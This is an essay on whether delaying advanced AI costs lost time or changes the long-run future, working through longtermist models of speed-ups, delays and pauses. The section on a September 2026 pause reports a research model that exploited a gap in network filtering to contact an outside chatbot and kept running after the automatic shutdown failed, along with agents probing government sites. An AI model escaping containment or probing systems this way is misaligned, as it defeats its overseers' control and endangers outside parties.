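# Valuing a delay to AI: lost time or a changed long-run future

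## Arriving sooner and arriving somewhere else: the basic distinction

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future deserve great moral weight, because that future could last very long and hold a very large number of lives. Longtermists usually distinguish between changing when a given future comes about and changing which future comes about. This distinction bears directly on the disagreement among governments, companies and researchers about whether to slow the development of artificial intelligence.

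Delaying advanced AI (roughly, systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do) by a year could deprive the world of a year of its benefits. It could also change the long-run future, perhaps because developers spend the year making the systems safer, or because a more reckless developer uses the year to catch up. These two effects require different calculations, and people who do only one of them can reach confident and opposite verdicts on the same policy.

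### Value as the area under a curve

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the future as a single curve. Years run along the horizontal axis. The height of the curve at any point is the value of humanity per year at that time, and the area underneath is the value of the whole future. In symbols, v(t) is the value per year at time t, the present is t = 0, and humanity ends at time τ. The total is then

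V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ,

where v̄ is the average value per year. A civilisation that lasts another 1,000 years at an average of 5 units a year has a future worth 5,000 units. To value an action, one draws the curve with the action and the curve without it and measures the area between them, subtracting any stretch where the new curve runs lower.

The definition of a "unit" depends on one's theory of value. For a classical utilitarian, the height of the curve is the total happiness in the world at that moment minus the total suffering. Others might add knowledge, art or the natural environment, or subtract something for inequality. Ord assumes only that value is roughly quantitative, so that it can be added up, and that each piece of value belongs to a particular time. The second assumption rules out judging history by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, because the value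 of another happy century would then depend on how people fared in all the others. The total view, which sums wellbeing, fits both assumptions, as do some person-affecting views, on which outcomes matter through their effects on particular people.

Ord also does not discount value merely because it comes later. Economists have good reasons to discount money, because people can invest it in the meantime and later recipients will probably be richer and gain less from each extra dollar. Neither reason applies to wellbeing itself. Ord also rejects the preference for having good things sooner as a reason to discount here, partly on moral grounds (people count equally whenever they live) and partly because experiments suggest that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefit goes to somebody else. Uncertainty is a reason to give distant benefits less weight, but weighting each possible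 future by its probability can account for that without a discount rate.

On this view, a delay is a loss only if it leaves less value in total. If a medical treatment arrives in 2041 instead of 2040, the loss is that people suffered or died in between, or that a good period turns out a year shorter, not the lateness itself. There is more than one answer to whether a delay reduces total value.

Ord acknowledges that the area under the curve measures only value. If personal freedoms or unbreakable rules matter morally in some other way, they have to be considered separately. For example, a government that bans a line of research might wrong the researchers even if the ban makes the future better, and the curve would not show that wrong, however carefully it was drawn.

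Nobody knows the shape of the curve. Our species is about 300,000 years old, a typical species lasts around a million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion, so even the curve's duration is uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more. Even so, Ord argues that some comparisons require only a few features of the curve, such as its current height, its final height and its duration.

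### From astronomical waste to trajectory changes

The distinction between *when* a future arrives and *which* future arrives goes back at least to *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). Bostrom argued that a standard utilitarian should put safety before speed. He started from the premise that a technologically mature civilisation could support an enormous number of good lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay in getting there forgoes lives that could have been worth living. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades, so a small increase in the chance of getting there at all outweighs the lost time. Bostrom estimated that one percentage point is worth more than ten million years of delay. He allowed that utilitarians who care mainly about people already alive have a stronger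 reason to hurry, since those people may die waiting.

The danger in this argument is what Bostrom calls an existential risk, meaning a risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently and drastically loses its potential. Bostrom's scheme thus covers delay and existential catastrophe. Ten years later, Nick Beckstead argued that the scheme leaves out a large part of what people can affect. He makes the argument at length in his doctoral thesis in philosophy at Rutgers University, Beckstead (2013), *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, and more briefly in a forum post, Beckstead (2013), *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*.

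Beckstead sorts the benefits of doing good into three kinds. Suppose a doctor cures a child's blindness. The child's better life is a proximate benefit, the short-run and fairly predictable kind that people normally have in mind. The child also grows up to be more productive, which makes the economy grow very slightly faster and may make some inventions arrive a little earlier. Beckstead calls this speeding up development, in which the world moves along its trajectory more quickly. The third kind is a trajectory change, in which an action alters the trajectory itself. Beckstead's "trajectory" is a bundle of graphs, with separate lines for wealth, technology, happiness, culture and how well things are going overall. Ord's curve corresponds to the last of these.

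Beckstead illustrates the difference between the second and third kinds with historical examples. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so Edison mostly made electric light arrive sooner. By contrast, the particular group of men who wrote the United States Constitution could easily have written something different, and the text is now hard to amend. Social scientists call this path dependence, and their stock example is the QWERTY keyboard, which suited early typewriters and survives because so many people have learned it. Beckstead means effects that last far longer.

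Beckstead uses these categories to dispute the last step of Bostrom's reasoning. Even if the future is astronomically valuable, and humanity's long-term potential therefore matters most, it doesn't follow that reducing existential risk is the best thing to do. A one per cent risk of extinction matters so much because it takes one per cent off the expected value of everything to come, but other changes can also add or remove a fraction of that value. A lasting improvement in the moral values that one generation passes to the next might make the whole future a thousandth or a millionth better. Preventing extinction would achieve more than that, but it might be much harder. Beckstead concludes that the argument supports a concern with trajectory changes in general, of which an existential catastrophe is an extreme case.

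In a reply that Beckstead printed under the post, Bostrom said that many trajectory changes already fall under existential risk, since getting stuck forever in a radically worse state counts as an existential catastrophe. He added that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and suggested that all sufficiently good civilisations might eventually drift towards the best track. If futures vary by degrees, he said, one needs "a more complicated calculation". Beckstead agreed that this is the key question, but insisted that nobody can rank existential risk above every other trajectory change on this argument alone without high confidence in such a drift.

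Beckstead seems right that the argument has a logical gap, which Bostrom's reply fills only under an assumption about how civilisations develop. But this does little to show that smaller trajectory changes are common or that anyone can steer them, and Beckstead concedes that most are very hard to predict. The disagreement affects how to value a delay to AI. If futures divide sharply into good and bad, we only need to ask whether a delay changes the odds of a good one. If they vary by degree, a delay could also be very valuable just by leading to somewhat better institutions around AI.

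### A change of pace also moves the curve

One could object that speeding up development is itself a change of trajectory. If everything happens faster, value per year in 2060 is higher than it would have been, so the curve has a different shape and the distinction seems to disappear.

Changing when civilisation reaches each stage and changing the stages themselves both alter its trajectory, and Ord treats both as ways of transforming a trajectory. The distinction is still useful, and it can be drawn by comparing the curve with an action to the curve without it. If sliding or stretching one curve along the time axis can make it match the other, civilisation passes through the same stages at the same heights and only the dates differ. If not, the action has changed something besides the dates. Here, "trajectory change" means only a lasting difference of this second kind. A "speed-up" means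 reaching the same stages sooner, a "delay" means reaching them later, and the "timing loss" is the value lost because the same future arrives late.

Ord uses "advancement" for what Beckstead calls speeding up development. Ord reserves "speed-up" for something stronger, a permanent rise in the rate of progress, which this report calls a "rate change" to avoid confusion. For example, a society might reorganise itself so that it achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101. It would be one year ahead after a century and ten years ahead after a millennium, and its lead would keep growing, whereas an advancement of one year remains a lead of one year forever.

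| Term | Beckstead's name | Ord's name | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | Speeding up development | Advancement | Shifts to the left by a fixed number of years |
| Delay | (The reverse) | Delay | Shifts to the right by a fixed number of years |
| Rate change | No separate name | Speed-up or slow-down | Squeezes or stretches along the time axis |
| Trajectory change | Trajectory change | Several names, such as "gain" for a fixed rise and "enhancement" for a proportional one | Changes in height, or breaks off early in a catastrophe |

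*Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "trajectory change" more narrowly, for improvements to the long-term future that don't come from preventing existential catastrophe. Beckstead's wider sense suits the question of AI better, because a delay might affect both the risk of catastrophe and how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

A speed-up can also *cause* a trajectory change, so one event can be both. Beckstead illustrates this with a rough calculation. Suppose there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers in the next hundred years, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this kills everyone. Suppose also that if humanity got through the same stages in 99 years, the chance of the initial war would fall by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%. Multiplying the four figures gives a fall in extinction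 risk of one in a hundred million. Beckstead takes the expected length of the future to be about ten billion years, so a one-year speed-up adds 100 expected years of civilisation.

The inputs are illustrative guesses. Beckstead is open to someone else's calculation coming out at minus 100, but finds it hard to believe that the effects on risk cancel to nearly nothing. That is plausible. The calculation gives some reason to think that the side effects of a year could be far larger than the year itself, but almost no reason to think they would be good rather than bad, and people disagree about which they would be in the case of AI.

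A delay to AI also differs from a delay to everything. A pure shift of the curve assumes that all development moves together, and the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Speeding up development* includes expected changes in values, laws and political systems in development, along with growth and technology. If AI is delayed by a year while lawmakers and safety researchers keep working, it arrives in a different world. Ord expects real attempts to advance progress to move some areas more than others, and suspects that this unevenness could account for most of the long-term value of such attempts.

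### Significance, persistence and contingency

To assess how much each kind of effect is worth, the philosopher William MacAskill (2022) proposes in *What We Owe the Future* looking at three features of the state of affairs an action brings about. Significance is the average value that the state of affairs adds while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the extent to which it depended on the action, rather than coming about anyway, perhaps later.

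*What We Owe the Future* applies this to the glyptodonts, large armoured animals that human hunters drove to extinction some 12,000 years ago. The significance of their extinction is how much worse the world is at any one time without them, counting the loss of the species itself, the shells and meat people could have used, and their role in the ecosystem. Its persistence is extreme, since they may stay extinct until the end of the universe. But MacAskill guesses that its contingency was low, because if the hunters who killed the last glyptodonts had spared them, others would probably have killed them later. The novel *Jane Eyre*, by contrast, was extremely contingent, because nobody else would ever have written it if Charlotte Brontë had not.

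The first two features are easy to confuse with general importance. *Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob 2022) separates them with two examples. Oslo could spend money on flu vaccines or on snow sculptures. Both would matter for one winter, but the vaccines would matter more during it. Stone sculptures might be less pretty than snow ones, but they would still be there in spring.

A technical report turns the three ideas into formulas. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, write V for the total value that a state of affairs contributes if the event happens, and T for how long it then lasts. ΔV and ΔT are the differences that the event makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

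- Significance = ΔV / ΔT
- Persistence = T
- Contingency = ΔT / T

Multiply the three and both ΔT and T cancel:

significance × persistence × contingency = ΔV.

The formula is true by definition, so it makes no prediction about the world. It is useful because it breaks one hopeless question ("how much did this event matter?") into three that people can at least argue about separately.

The algebra defines significance more strictly than the book's wording does, as the average value over the *extra* time that the event brings about, not over the whole life of the state of affairs. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with four periods in which some feature of the world would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units. Without the event, the feature is present in periods two and three. With it, the feature is present in all four. The event therefore adds 1 + 8 = 9 units over two extra periods, so its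 significance is 4.5. Persistence is 4 and contingency is one half, so the product is 4.5 × 4 × ½ = 9, which matches the units added. Using the average over all four periods (15 / 4 = 3.75) would give 7.5 instead.

In the technical report, a contingency of 1 means that the state of affairs would never have existed without the event, and 0 means that the event made no difference to how long it lasted. Jakob restates contingency as the share of time that would have come about anyway, which reverses the scale. The multiplication works only with the technical report's version.

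These definitions run into a problem when an event improves something without making it last longer. Suppose a library will stand for a century whatever happens, and a donor gives it better books. The library's duration doesn't change, so ΔT is zero and calculating significance requires dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues say that their definitions make most intuitive sense when an event mainly adds time, and they sketch an alternative with significance as V / T and contingency as ΔV / V. (In the four-period example this gives 3.75 × 4 × 0.6, which is again 9.) Often one can instead redescribe the state of affairs, because the duration of "a library with these better books" does depend on the donor. Similarly, "the existence of advanced AI" and "advanced AI under accountable control" are different states of affairs, and a delay may have little effect on how long the first lasts but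 a large effect on how long the second does.

Uncertainty also requires replacing V and T with their expected values. Suppose a treaty would last 1,000 years and be worth 1 unit a year, and a campaign raises the chance that governments sign it from 50% to 60%. The expected duration is 600 years with the campaign and 500 without it, so contingency is 100 / 600, or one sixth, and the campaign is worth 1 × 600 × ⅙ = 100 units. Setting contingency at 0.1, because the campaign makes the difference in only 10% of cases, would give the wrong answer of 60. This error comes from averaging the three factors separately and then multiplying the averages, which MacAskill and colleagues warn against.

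Hyde (2023), in *Ethics in Progress*, counts this way of quantifying the future among longtermism's problems and concludes that a properly long-term view "reduces to absurdity". The formula can't settle that dispute, but it makes it harder to state a claim about importance without making the guess about persistence explicit.

### An invention ten years early

Suppose an engineer invents a cheap water filter that is worth 5 units a year to the households that use it. They use it for 200 years, until the rivers are clean and nobody needs it any more. If the engineer had taken up another trade, someone else would have invented the same filter ten years later.

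Significance is 5 and persistence is 200 years. Only ten of those years depend on this engineer, so contingency is 10 / 200 = 0.05, and the invention is worth 5 × 200 × 0.05 = 50 units. Crediting the engineer with the filter's entire history would give 1,000 units, twenty times too much.

If the rivers instead stay dirty for 2,000 years, persistence rises tenfold, but contingency drops to 10 / 2,000, so the value is still 50. For any speed-up of d years that doesn't change the end date, persistence is T and contingency is d / T, so T cancels and the value is significance × d. This is why a long future adds so little to the loss from a pure delay.

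The engineer also chooses between two shapes of connector for the filter. Towns lay their pipes to fit the connector, and nobody will pay to replace them afterwards. The better shape saves households 0.5 units a year compared with the worse one, which would have become standard without the engineer. Significance is 0.5 units a year, persistence is 200 years, and contingency is 1, so the choice of connector is worth 100 units, double the value of inventing the filter early. If the connector lasted 2,000 years, the choice would be worth 1,000 units, while inventing the filter early would still be worth 50.

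The figure of 50 assumes that inventing the filter earlier doesn't change the date it falls out of use. Suppose instead that it falls out of use exactly 200 years after its invention. Households then get it ten years earlier and lose it ten years earlier, so if its yearly value is constant, the head start is worth nothing. Whether the end date stays fixed or moves with the start date will matter just as much for civilisation as a whole.

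The existence of advanced AI seems more like the filter, at least while many groups are able to build it. The history of farming gives this some support. Ord notes that farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, and infers that whoever started it first in any one place probably only made it happen sooner. But AI will arrive with particular safeguards and under the control of particular people, and some of those features may be more like the connector, hard to replace once they are in place. If so, a delay that affects them could matter far more than the years lost, for better or worse.

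### The order of the valuation

It helps to estimate the value of the lost time first, because that is easier than estimating the value of a change in direction. We can then ask how much the odds of a good future would have to improve to make up for the loss.

1. State what the delay holds back, for how long, and compared with what course of events.
2. Calculate the timing loss, on the assumption that the same future arrives late.
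3. Count what people alive today would lose. Some of them would die before the benefits came, and moral theories disagree about how much extra weight this deserves.
4. Estimate significance: how much value per year separates the futures that a delay might make more or less likely.
5. Estimate persistence: how long that difference would last, which depends heavily on whether AI locks some features of the world in place.
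6. Estimate contingency, and with it the direction of the effect: how far the delay itself changes which future arrives, and whether for better or worse.
7. Combine the results and find the break-even shift, the smallest rise in the probability of a good future that makes up for the cost of the delay.

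## Stating what is delayed, for how long, and compared with what

People use "delaying AI" to describe a treaty that bans one technology, a halt to training at a single company, or a decision to keep a finished system off the market. These hold back different things for different lengths of time, so anyone valuing a delay has to say which one they mean.

### What the delay holds back

The simplest case is a delay to everything. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts science, technology, the economy, culture and moral norms all a year ahead of where they would have been. A delay to all progress would instead put them all a year behind, and only this kind of delay shifts the curve of progress without changing its shape. No AI policy would delay everything equally. A long worldwide depression would come closer, though it would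 probably still set some areas back more than others.

If only AI is delayed, it arrives later in a world that has kept changing. Part of the effect still resembles a shift, because anything that only advanced AI can provide comes later, along with any science that depends on it.

A pause in training is narrower still. Training is the stage at which developers use large amounts of computing power to make a model more capable. If they stop, people can keep using existing models and lose only the improvements they would otherwise have had.

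Developers can also finish a system and then wait to release it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, separates the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly what "advanced AI" means here) is ready to deploy from any further wait that people choose. The launch date is the sum of the two:

T = T_agi + T_pause.

A month added to either period delays the launch by a month, but safety researchers can study the finished system only in the second, which affects Bostrom's advice on when to pause. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, did something similar on a small scale in September 2026, when it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the version "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). If a developer keeps using an unreleased system in its own research, the public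 waits, but work on the next system may not slow down.

Finally, governments or companies might stretch out an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. MacAskill discusses ways to do this in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), mainly to give people and institutions more time to react. Suppose the explosion would start in 2030 and last one year, and governments spread it over three. Nothing before 2030 changes, and everything after the explosion comes two years late. That two-year delay is like a shift, but the slowdown also adds time for decisions during the explosion, which is the reason for doing it.

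### Changing the order of events

Ord uses "differential progress" to mean advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. Delaying AI while other things advance changes the order of events in the same way.

Suppose that, without a delay, developers would build advanced AI in 2032 and researchers would find a reliable way to check its goals in 2033. If everything happens two years later, in 2034 and 2035, the world still spends a year with powerful systems that nobody can check. If only AI is delayed by two years, it arrives in 2034, a year after the method for checking it. Advanced AI is two years late in both cases, but only the second avoids the dangerous year when nobody can check it.

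The reordering could also do harm. If relations between the great powers get worse during those two years, AI will arrive at a more dangerous time. So a "differential" delay isn't a pure shift, but it could make things better or worse.

Ord argues that the usual case for progress doesn't rule out that advancing everything would be bad, without claiming that it would be. If it were bad, but advancing some parts were good, then advancing only the other parts would probably be even worse than advancing everything. That might be a reason to promote moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay progress in technology, science and the economy.

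It is hard to delay AI without also delaying some of the work meant to make it safe. In the summer of 2026, after a security incident, OpenAI stopped many of its research workloads until they met stricter security rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work (research on making AI systems behave as intended) to the new, more secure environments first, which suggests the halt had interrupted some of that work too. A proposal for a delay should therefore specify whether safety researchers keep their access to the strongest models. If they don't, the delay may change the order of events less than its supporters hope.

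### Why a 12-month pause isn't a 12-month delay

The timing loss from a pause depends on how much later advanced AI arrives. This can be very different from the pause's stated length, which is how long somebody stops work.

A pause may delay AI by less than the length of the pause if others carry on. Bostrom warns that work on AI might continue elsewhere, perhaps in secret, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. How much this shortens the delay is a separate question from whether it makes the outcome worse.

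Chips and ideas also accumulate during a pause. Bostrom describes a pause in which hardware and algorithms keep improving, so that lifting it releases a sudden burst of progress, which could be riskier than steady progress. The burst also recovers some of the lost time. Ord expects a field that advances alone to be held up by the fields that didn't advance. The reverse also seems likely, since a field that has been held back alone should catch up more easily once everything it depends on has moved ahead.

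In an illustrative example, the leading developer is on course to build advanced AI in 24 months, and its closest rivals in 28. The leader now stops for 12 months.

A 12-month pause moves the leader's finish from month 24 to month 36. If the rivals don't speed up, they still finish in month 28, so the world waits an extra 4 months rather than 12. If they also close half of that 4-month gap by hiring engineers and buying chips that would otherwise have gone to the leader, they finish in month 26, and the pause delays advanced AI by about 2 months.

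In symbols, if P is the length of the pause, L is how far behind the closest rivals are, and r is the share of the lost ground that developers recover, then

delay = (1 − r) × min(P, L),

where min(P, L) is the smaller of the two. If every developer stops, no rival sets a limit, and P takes the place of min(P, L).

| Case | Pause (months) | Rivals' lag (months) | Share recovered | Delay (months) |
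|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader stops alone | 12 | 4 | ½ | 2 |
| Leader stops for twice as long | 24 | 4 | ½ | 2 |
| Leader stops briefly | 3 | 4 | ½ | 1.5 |
| Rivals are level with the leader | 12 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Every developer stops | 12 | No rival continues | ½ | 6 |

Once a lone developer has paused for longer than its rivals' lag, pausing longer doesn't delay AI any further. Getting the rivals to pause too adds a good deal of delay. A bigger lead also helps, and MacAskill values a lead partly because it gives the leader room to stop and start again.

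This crude formula treats the rivals' lag as fixed, but rivals who keep up by copying the leader would slow down once they had less to copy, which would lengthen the delay. The recovered share would probably also vary with the length of the pause, since a longer pause leaves more time for chips and ideas to build up.

The lag is also hard to measure. Release dates are a poor guide because developers don't release everything as soon as it is ready. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic giving some models to selected partners first and slowing the release of others. The 4 months in the example is therefore an assumption, as is the recovered half.

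Some pauses have no stated length. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed "common limits" on capability, which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Valuing such a pause requires estimating how long the milestone would take and allowing for the chance that nobody reaches it.

Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that the companies' scores aren't comparable, because Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word, which lowers their perplexity per piece. A naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Such a limit could stop one company while another of similar ability carried on, so the pause would not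 be fully shared. Agreement may be hard to reach even without this problem. The Information, in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, expected OpenAI to discover that pacing the technology is difficult and that getting all the leading developers to agree on how to do it together is even harder.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that, before the pause, a research model in a restricted environment found a gap in the network's filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

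The halt covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools (outside software that a model can operate). Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models kept running. OpenAI therefore paused training while existing models stayed in use, and the pause overlapped with the delay to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

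OpenAI gave a condition for restarting instead of a date. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) quotes the company saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that in October OpenAI announced it had restarted reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) and internal use of its most advanced models.

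The pause lasted eleven days, but it may have set OpenAI's own schedule back by more than that, because the company abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one, losing some of the work already done. It had also made lasting changes after an earlier pause in August, when it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. Using that much computing power for monitoring slows work for as long as it continues, so it is more like a slower rate of progress than a one-off delay. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

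The effect on when the world gets advanced AI was probably smaller, because rivals didn't stop. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But it did slow down somewhat. Beijing Business Today reported in late September that Anthropic had paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

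*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a later post by the company, mentions that OpenAI described its pause as having a competitive cost. This means losing ground to rivals, so it suggests that the pause delayed OpenAI's own progress by more than any delay it caused to AI worldwide.

If OpenAI was more than eleven days ahead and nobody recovered any of the time, the halt alone delayed advanced AI by eleven days, and the lost training run may have added to that. If a rival was level with OpenAI, the delay was close to zero. A delay of between zero and a few weeks seems a reasonable guess, though nobody can predict the arrival of advanced AI precisely enough to check it.

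### Choosing the baseline

The loss from a delay is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Advanced AI normally arrives in both cases, so comparing a delay with a world where AI never arrives repeats the earlier mistake of crediting the engineer with the water filter's entire history.

It is easy to confuse a delay with a permanent ban. If AI could cure most diseases, that would count heavily against a permanent ban, but a 2-month pause would delay those cures by only 2 months. People who died in those 2 months would miss the cures entirely. Ord similarly points out that progress could be much better than stagnation even if advancing it by a year did no good. Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, then turns to the more realistic choice of when to launch.

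Bostrom stresses that the world without superintelligence has dangers of its own, including disease, ageing and risks from other technologies. A longer delay means longer exposure to them, so it is a mistake to treat waiting as safe, and the added exposure should count against a delay.

The baseline should include any pauses developers would make anyway. OpenAI paused twice within three months and expected to do so again. If developers would stop for 2 months without a law, a law that makes them stop for 12 adds at most 10 months of delay. An early pause might also prevent an accident that would have led to a much longer pause, in which case advanced AI could arrive sooner.

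The possibility that AI never arrives matters if a pause makes it more likely. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become permanent, or that governments could keep extending it. Suppose advanced AI would bring steady benefits for 1,000 years, and a pause meant to delay it by 2 months adds a 1% chance of losing them all. The expected loss from that chance is 10 years of benefits, 60 times the loss from the 2-month delay. Only the added chance counts, because governments might ban AI permanently even without an earlier pause, for example after a serious accident.

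## Calculating the loss from reaching the same future later

Suppose a delay only makes every invention and institution arrive a year later than it otherwise would have. The loss can seem tiny, because one year is a very small part of a very long future. It can also seem enormous, because everyone born from now on would live in a slightly less advanced world than they could have had, and there may be a huge number of them.

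Ord calculates the loss in his chapter on humanity's trajectory in *Essays on Longtermism* (eds. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). The loss depends a great deal on what brings the future to an end, but hardly at all on how long the future lasts.

The remaining examples assume a delay of one year and a future that lasts 1,000,000 years. The present is worth 1 unit per year. Value rises to 100 units per year fairly early and stays there until the end, so the future is worth about 100 million units in total. These numbers are illustrative. A million years is the typical lifespan of a species, and the hundredfold rise represents a civilisation with more people, better lives or both.

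### Cutting the future into slices

Ord starts with a speed-up, in which all of civilisation jumps ahead by a short time δt. Without the jump, value per year follows a curve that ends at τ, when humanity ends. The first slice of this curve, of width δt, is A, and the rest is B. C is the slice of width δt that would have come next if humanity hadn't ended at τ.

Without the speed-up, humanity gets A and B:

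V = A + B.

With it, humanity skips A, goes through B early, and has time for C before the end date:

V* = B + C.

B is in both futures, so it drops out of the difference:

V* − V = C − A.

Both remaining slices are narrow enough to treat as rectangles. A is about as tall as value per year now, v(0), and C is about as tall as value per year at the end, v(τ). The speed-up is therefore worth about

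(v(τ) − v(0)) × δt.

This approximation works if value changes slowly at the two ends of the curve, however it changes in between. Ord calculates that if value at the ends changes by less than 5% a year, the estimate of each slice is accurate to within 5% for a shift of up to a year.

For a delay of d years, the signs reverse. Ord suggests modelling it as d extra years at the present level, followed by the original curve. Humanity gains a slice at the start worth v(0) × d. If the end date doesn't change, it also runs out of time before the last slice, worth v(τ) × d. The change in total value is

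−(v(τ) − v(0)) × d.

With the standard numbers, a one-year delay adds a year worth 1 unit and removes a year worth 100, for a net loss of 99 units, or about one millionth of the value of the whole future.

The loss of 99 units is a millionth of the future's value, but it is also as much value as the whole world now produces in 99 years. People who call the loss tiny and those who call it huge may be describing the same number. The share is more useful for comparing a delay with changes to the whole future, but the loss is not trivial in ordinary terms.

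The 99 units are also the loss from delaying all progress. Ord thinks moving all progress forward by a year might take about a year's work by everyone alive. A one-year delay to AI alone holds back less progress, so on these numbers the loss from reaching the same future later is probably below 99 units.

### Why a longer future doesn't make the loss bigger

The length of the future, τ, doesn't appear in the result as a separate factor. This seems to conflict with the idea that every later generation loses something.

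Every generation may lose something from a one-year delay, but the total loss is limited to the total rise in yearly value. If civilisation climbs from 1 to 100, someone living in year 500 gets the world of year 499 and loses the difference in value between the two. Someone in year 501 loses the difference between years 500 and 501. Over all the years, these differences add up to 99, however long the climb takes. If it takes a century, a few generations each lose a lot, while if it takes a million years, a great many generations each lose very little. Once value stops rising, people lose nothing by being a year behind.

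If the future lasted a billion years instead of a million, a one-year delay would still lose 99 units, but that loss would fall to about a billionth of the future's total value. Ord points out that length could still matter indirectly, because a civilisation with more time might reach a higher level of value.

The formula has the odd consequence that, with a fixed end, the loss depends on how good the last year is, even if that year is quite unlike the years before it. Suppose civilisation spends almost the whole million years at 100 but declines to 1 shortly before it ends. A one-year delay then causes no loss, because civilisation enters and leaves the good period a year later. The figure of 99 assumes that the good period lasts until the end.

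### When the end moves too

So far we have assumed that civilisation ends on a fixed date. Economists call such an end exogenous, meaning that something outside civilisation's progress sets it. Examples are the Sun burning out and an asteroid that arrives on the same day however advanced we are. But civilisation might end when it reaches a certain *stage*, which comes sooner if progress is faster. This is an endogenous, or moving, end. Ord's simplest example is a technology that inevitably leads to human extinction soon after its discovery.

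With a moving end, a speed-up brings the final date forward by δt as well. Humanity skips A and never gets C, so V* = B, and the change in value is

V* − V = −A ≈ −v(0) × δt.

A delay again does the opposite. Everything, including the end, happens d years later, and humanity gains

v(0) × d.

With the standard numbers, a one-year delay is now a gain of 1 unit, because civilisation gets an extra year at today's level and then all the same years it would have had anyway.

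In the Forethought essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord uses this result to question a common argument for progress. The argument is that life has generally been getting better, so if all progress came a year sooner, people at almost every later date would be better off. Ord accepts this if the end date is fixed. If the end also comes a year sooner, Ord compares the speed-up to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best tracks sooner but hears one fewer track. By the same analogy, a delay is like playing the early track twice.

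Extinction from an asteroid or a supervolcano would be a fixed end. Ord lists nuclear war, using up resources too early, and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence as moving ends. He finds both kinds very plausible and doesn't try to settle which is more likely. Historians' evidence that progress has improved people's lives is therefore not enough to show that we should want more of it sooner, since progress might also have brought our end closer.

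Ord suggests that economists have overlooked this because their models often let progress continue forever. In such a model, a speed-up can always bring forward benefits from the following year, because there is no final year after which nothing is left to bring forward. Ord finds this uncomfortably similar to a Ponzi scheme, which pays each round of investors with money from the next.

The argument seems correct, but it does more to weaken the case for hurrying than to support waiting. The gain from a pure delay with a moving end is one hundred-millionth of the value of the future, so nobody would delay AI for that reason alone.

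We don't know which kind of end we face, so it makes sense to average over both. If p is the probability that the end is fixed, the expected loss from a one-year delay is

99p − 1 × (1 − p) = 100p − 1.

At p = 50%, the expected loss is 49 units. A pure delay has an expected loss whenever p is above 1%, because a year at the end is worth so much more than a year now. The possibility of a fixed end therefore counts for far more than the possibility of a moving end, even for someone who thinks a moving end is much more likely. Someone who expects the last years to be no better than the present would conclude that a delay loses nothing if the end is fixed and gains a little if it moves.

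The gain with a moving end also depends on the present having positive value. Ord's curve can include animals, and some people think the suffering on factory farms outweighs everything good about human life today. If the present is worth −1 per year, a delay with a moving end loses 1 unit instead of gaining 1, and the loss with a fixed end rises to 101.

### An extra year of danger

Ord points out that the simple model compares two futures with known end dates, whereas in reality every year carries some chance of catastrophe. If skipping a year also skips that year's risk, a speed-up could be good even when all later risks come sooner.

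A delay might expose civilisation to an extra year of today's dangers, followed by all the later ones. If the extra year carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the expected loss is a millionth of 100 million units, or 100 units, compared with the 1 unit gained. The delay is a net gain only if the added risk is below about one in 100 million.

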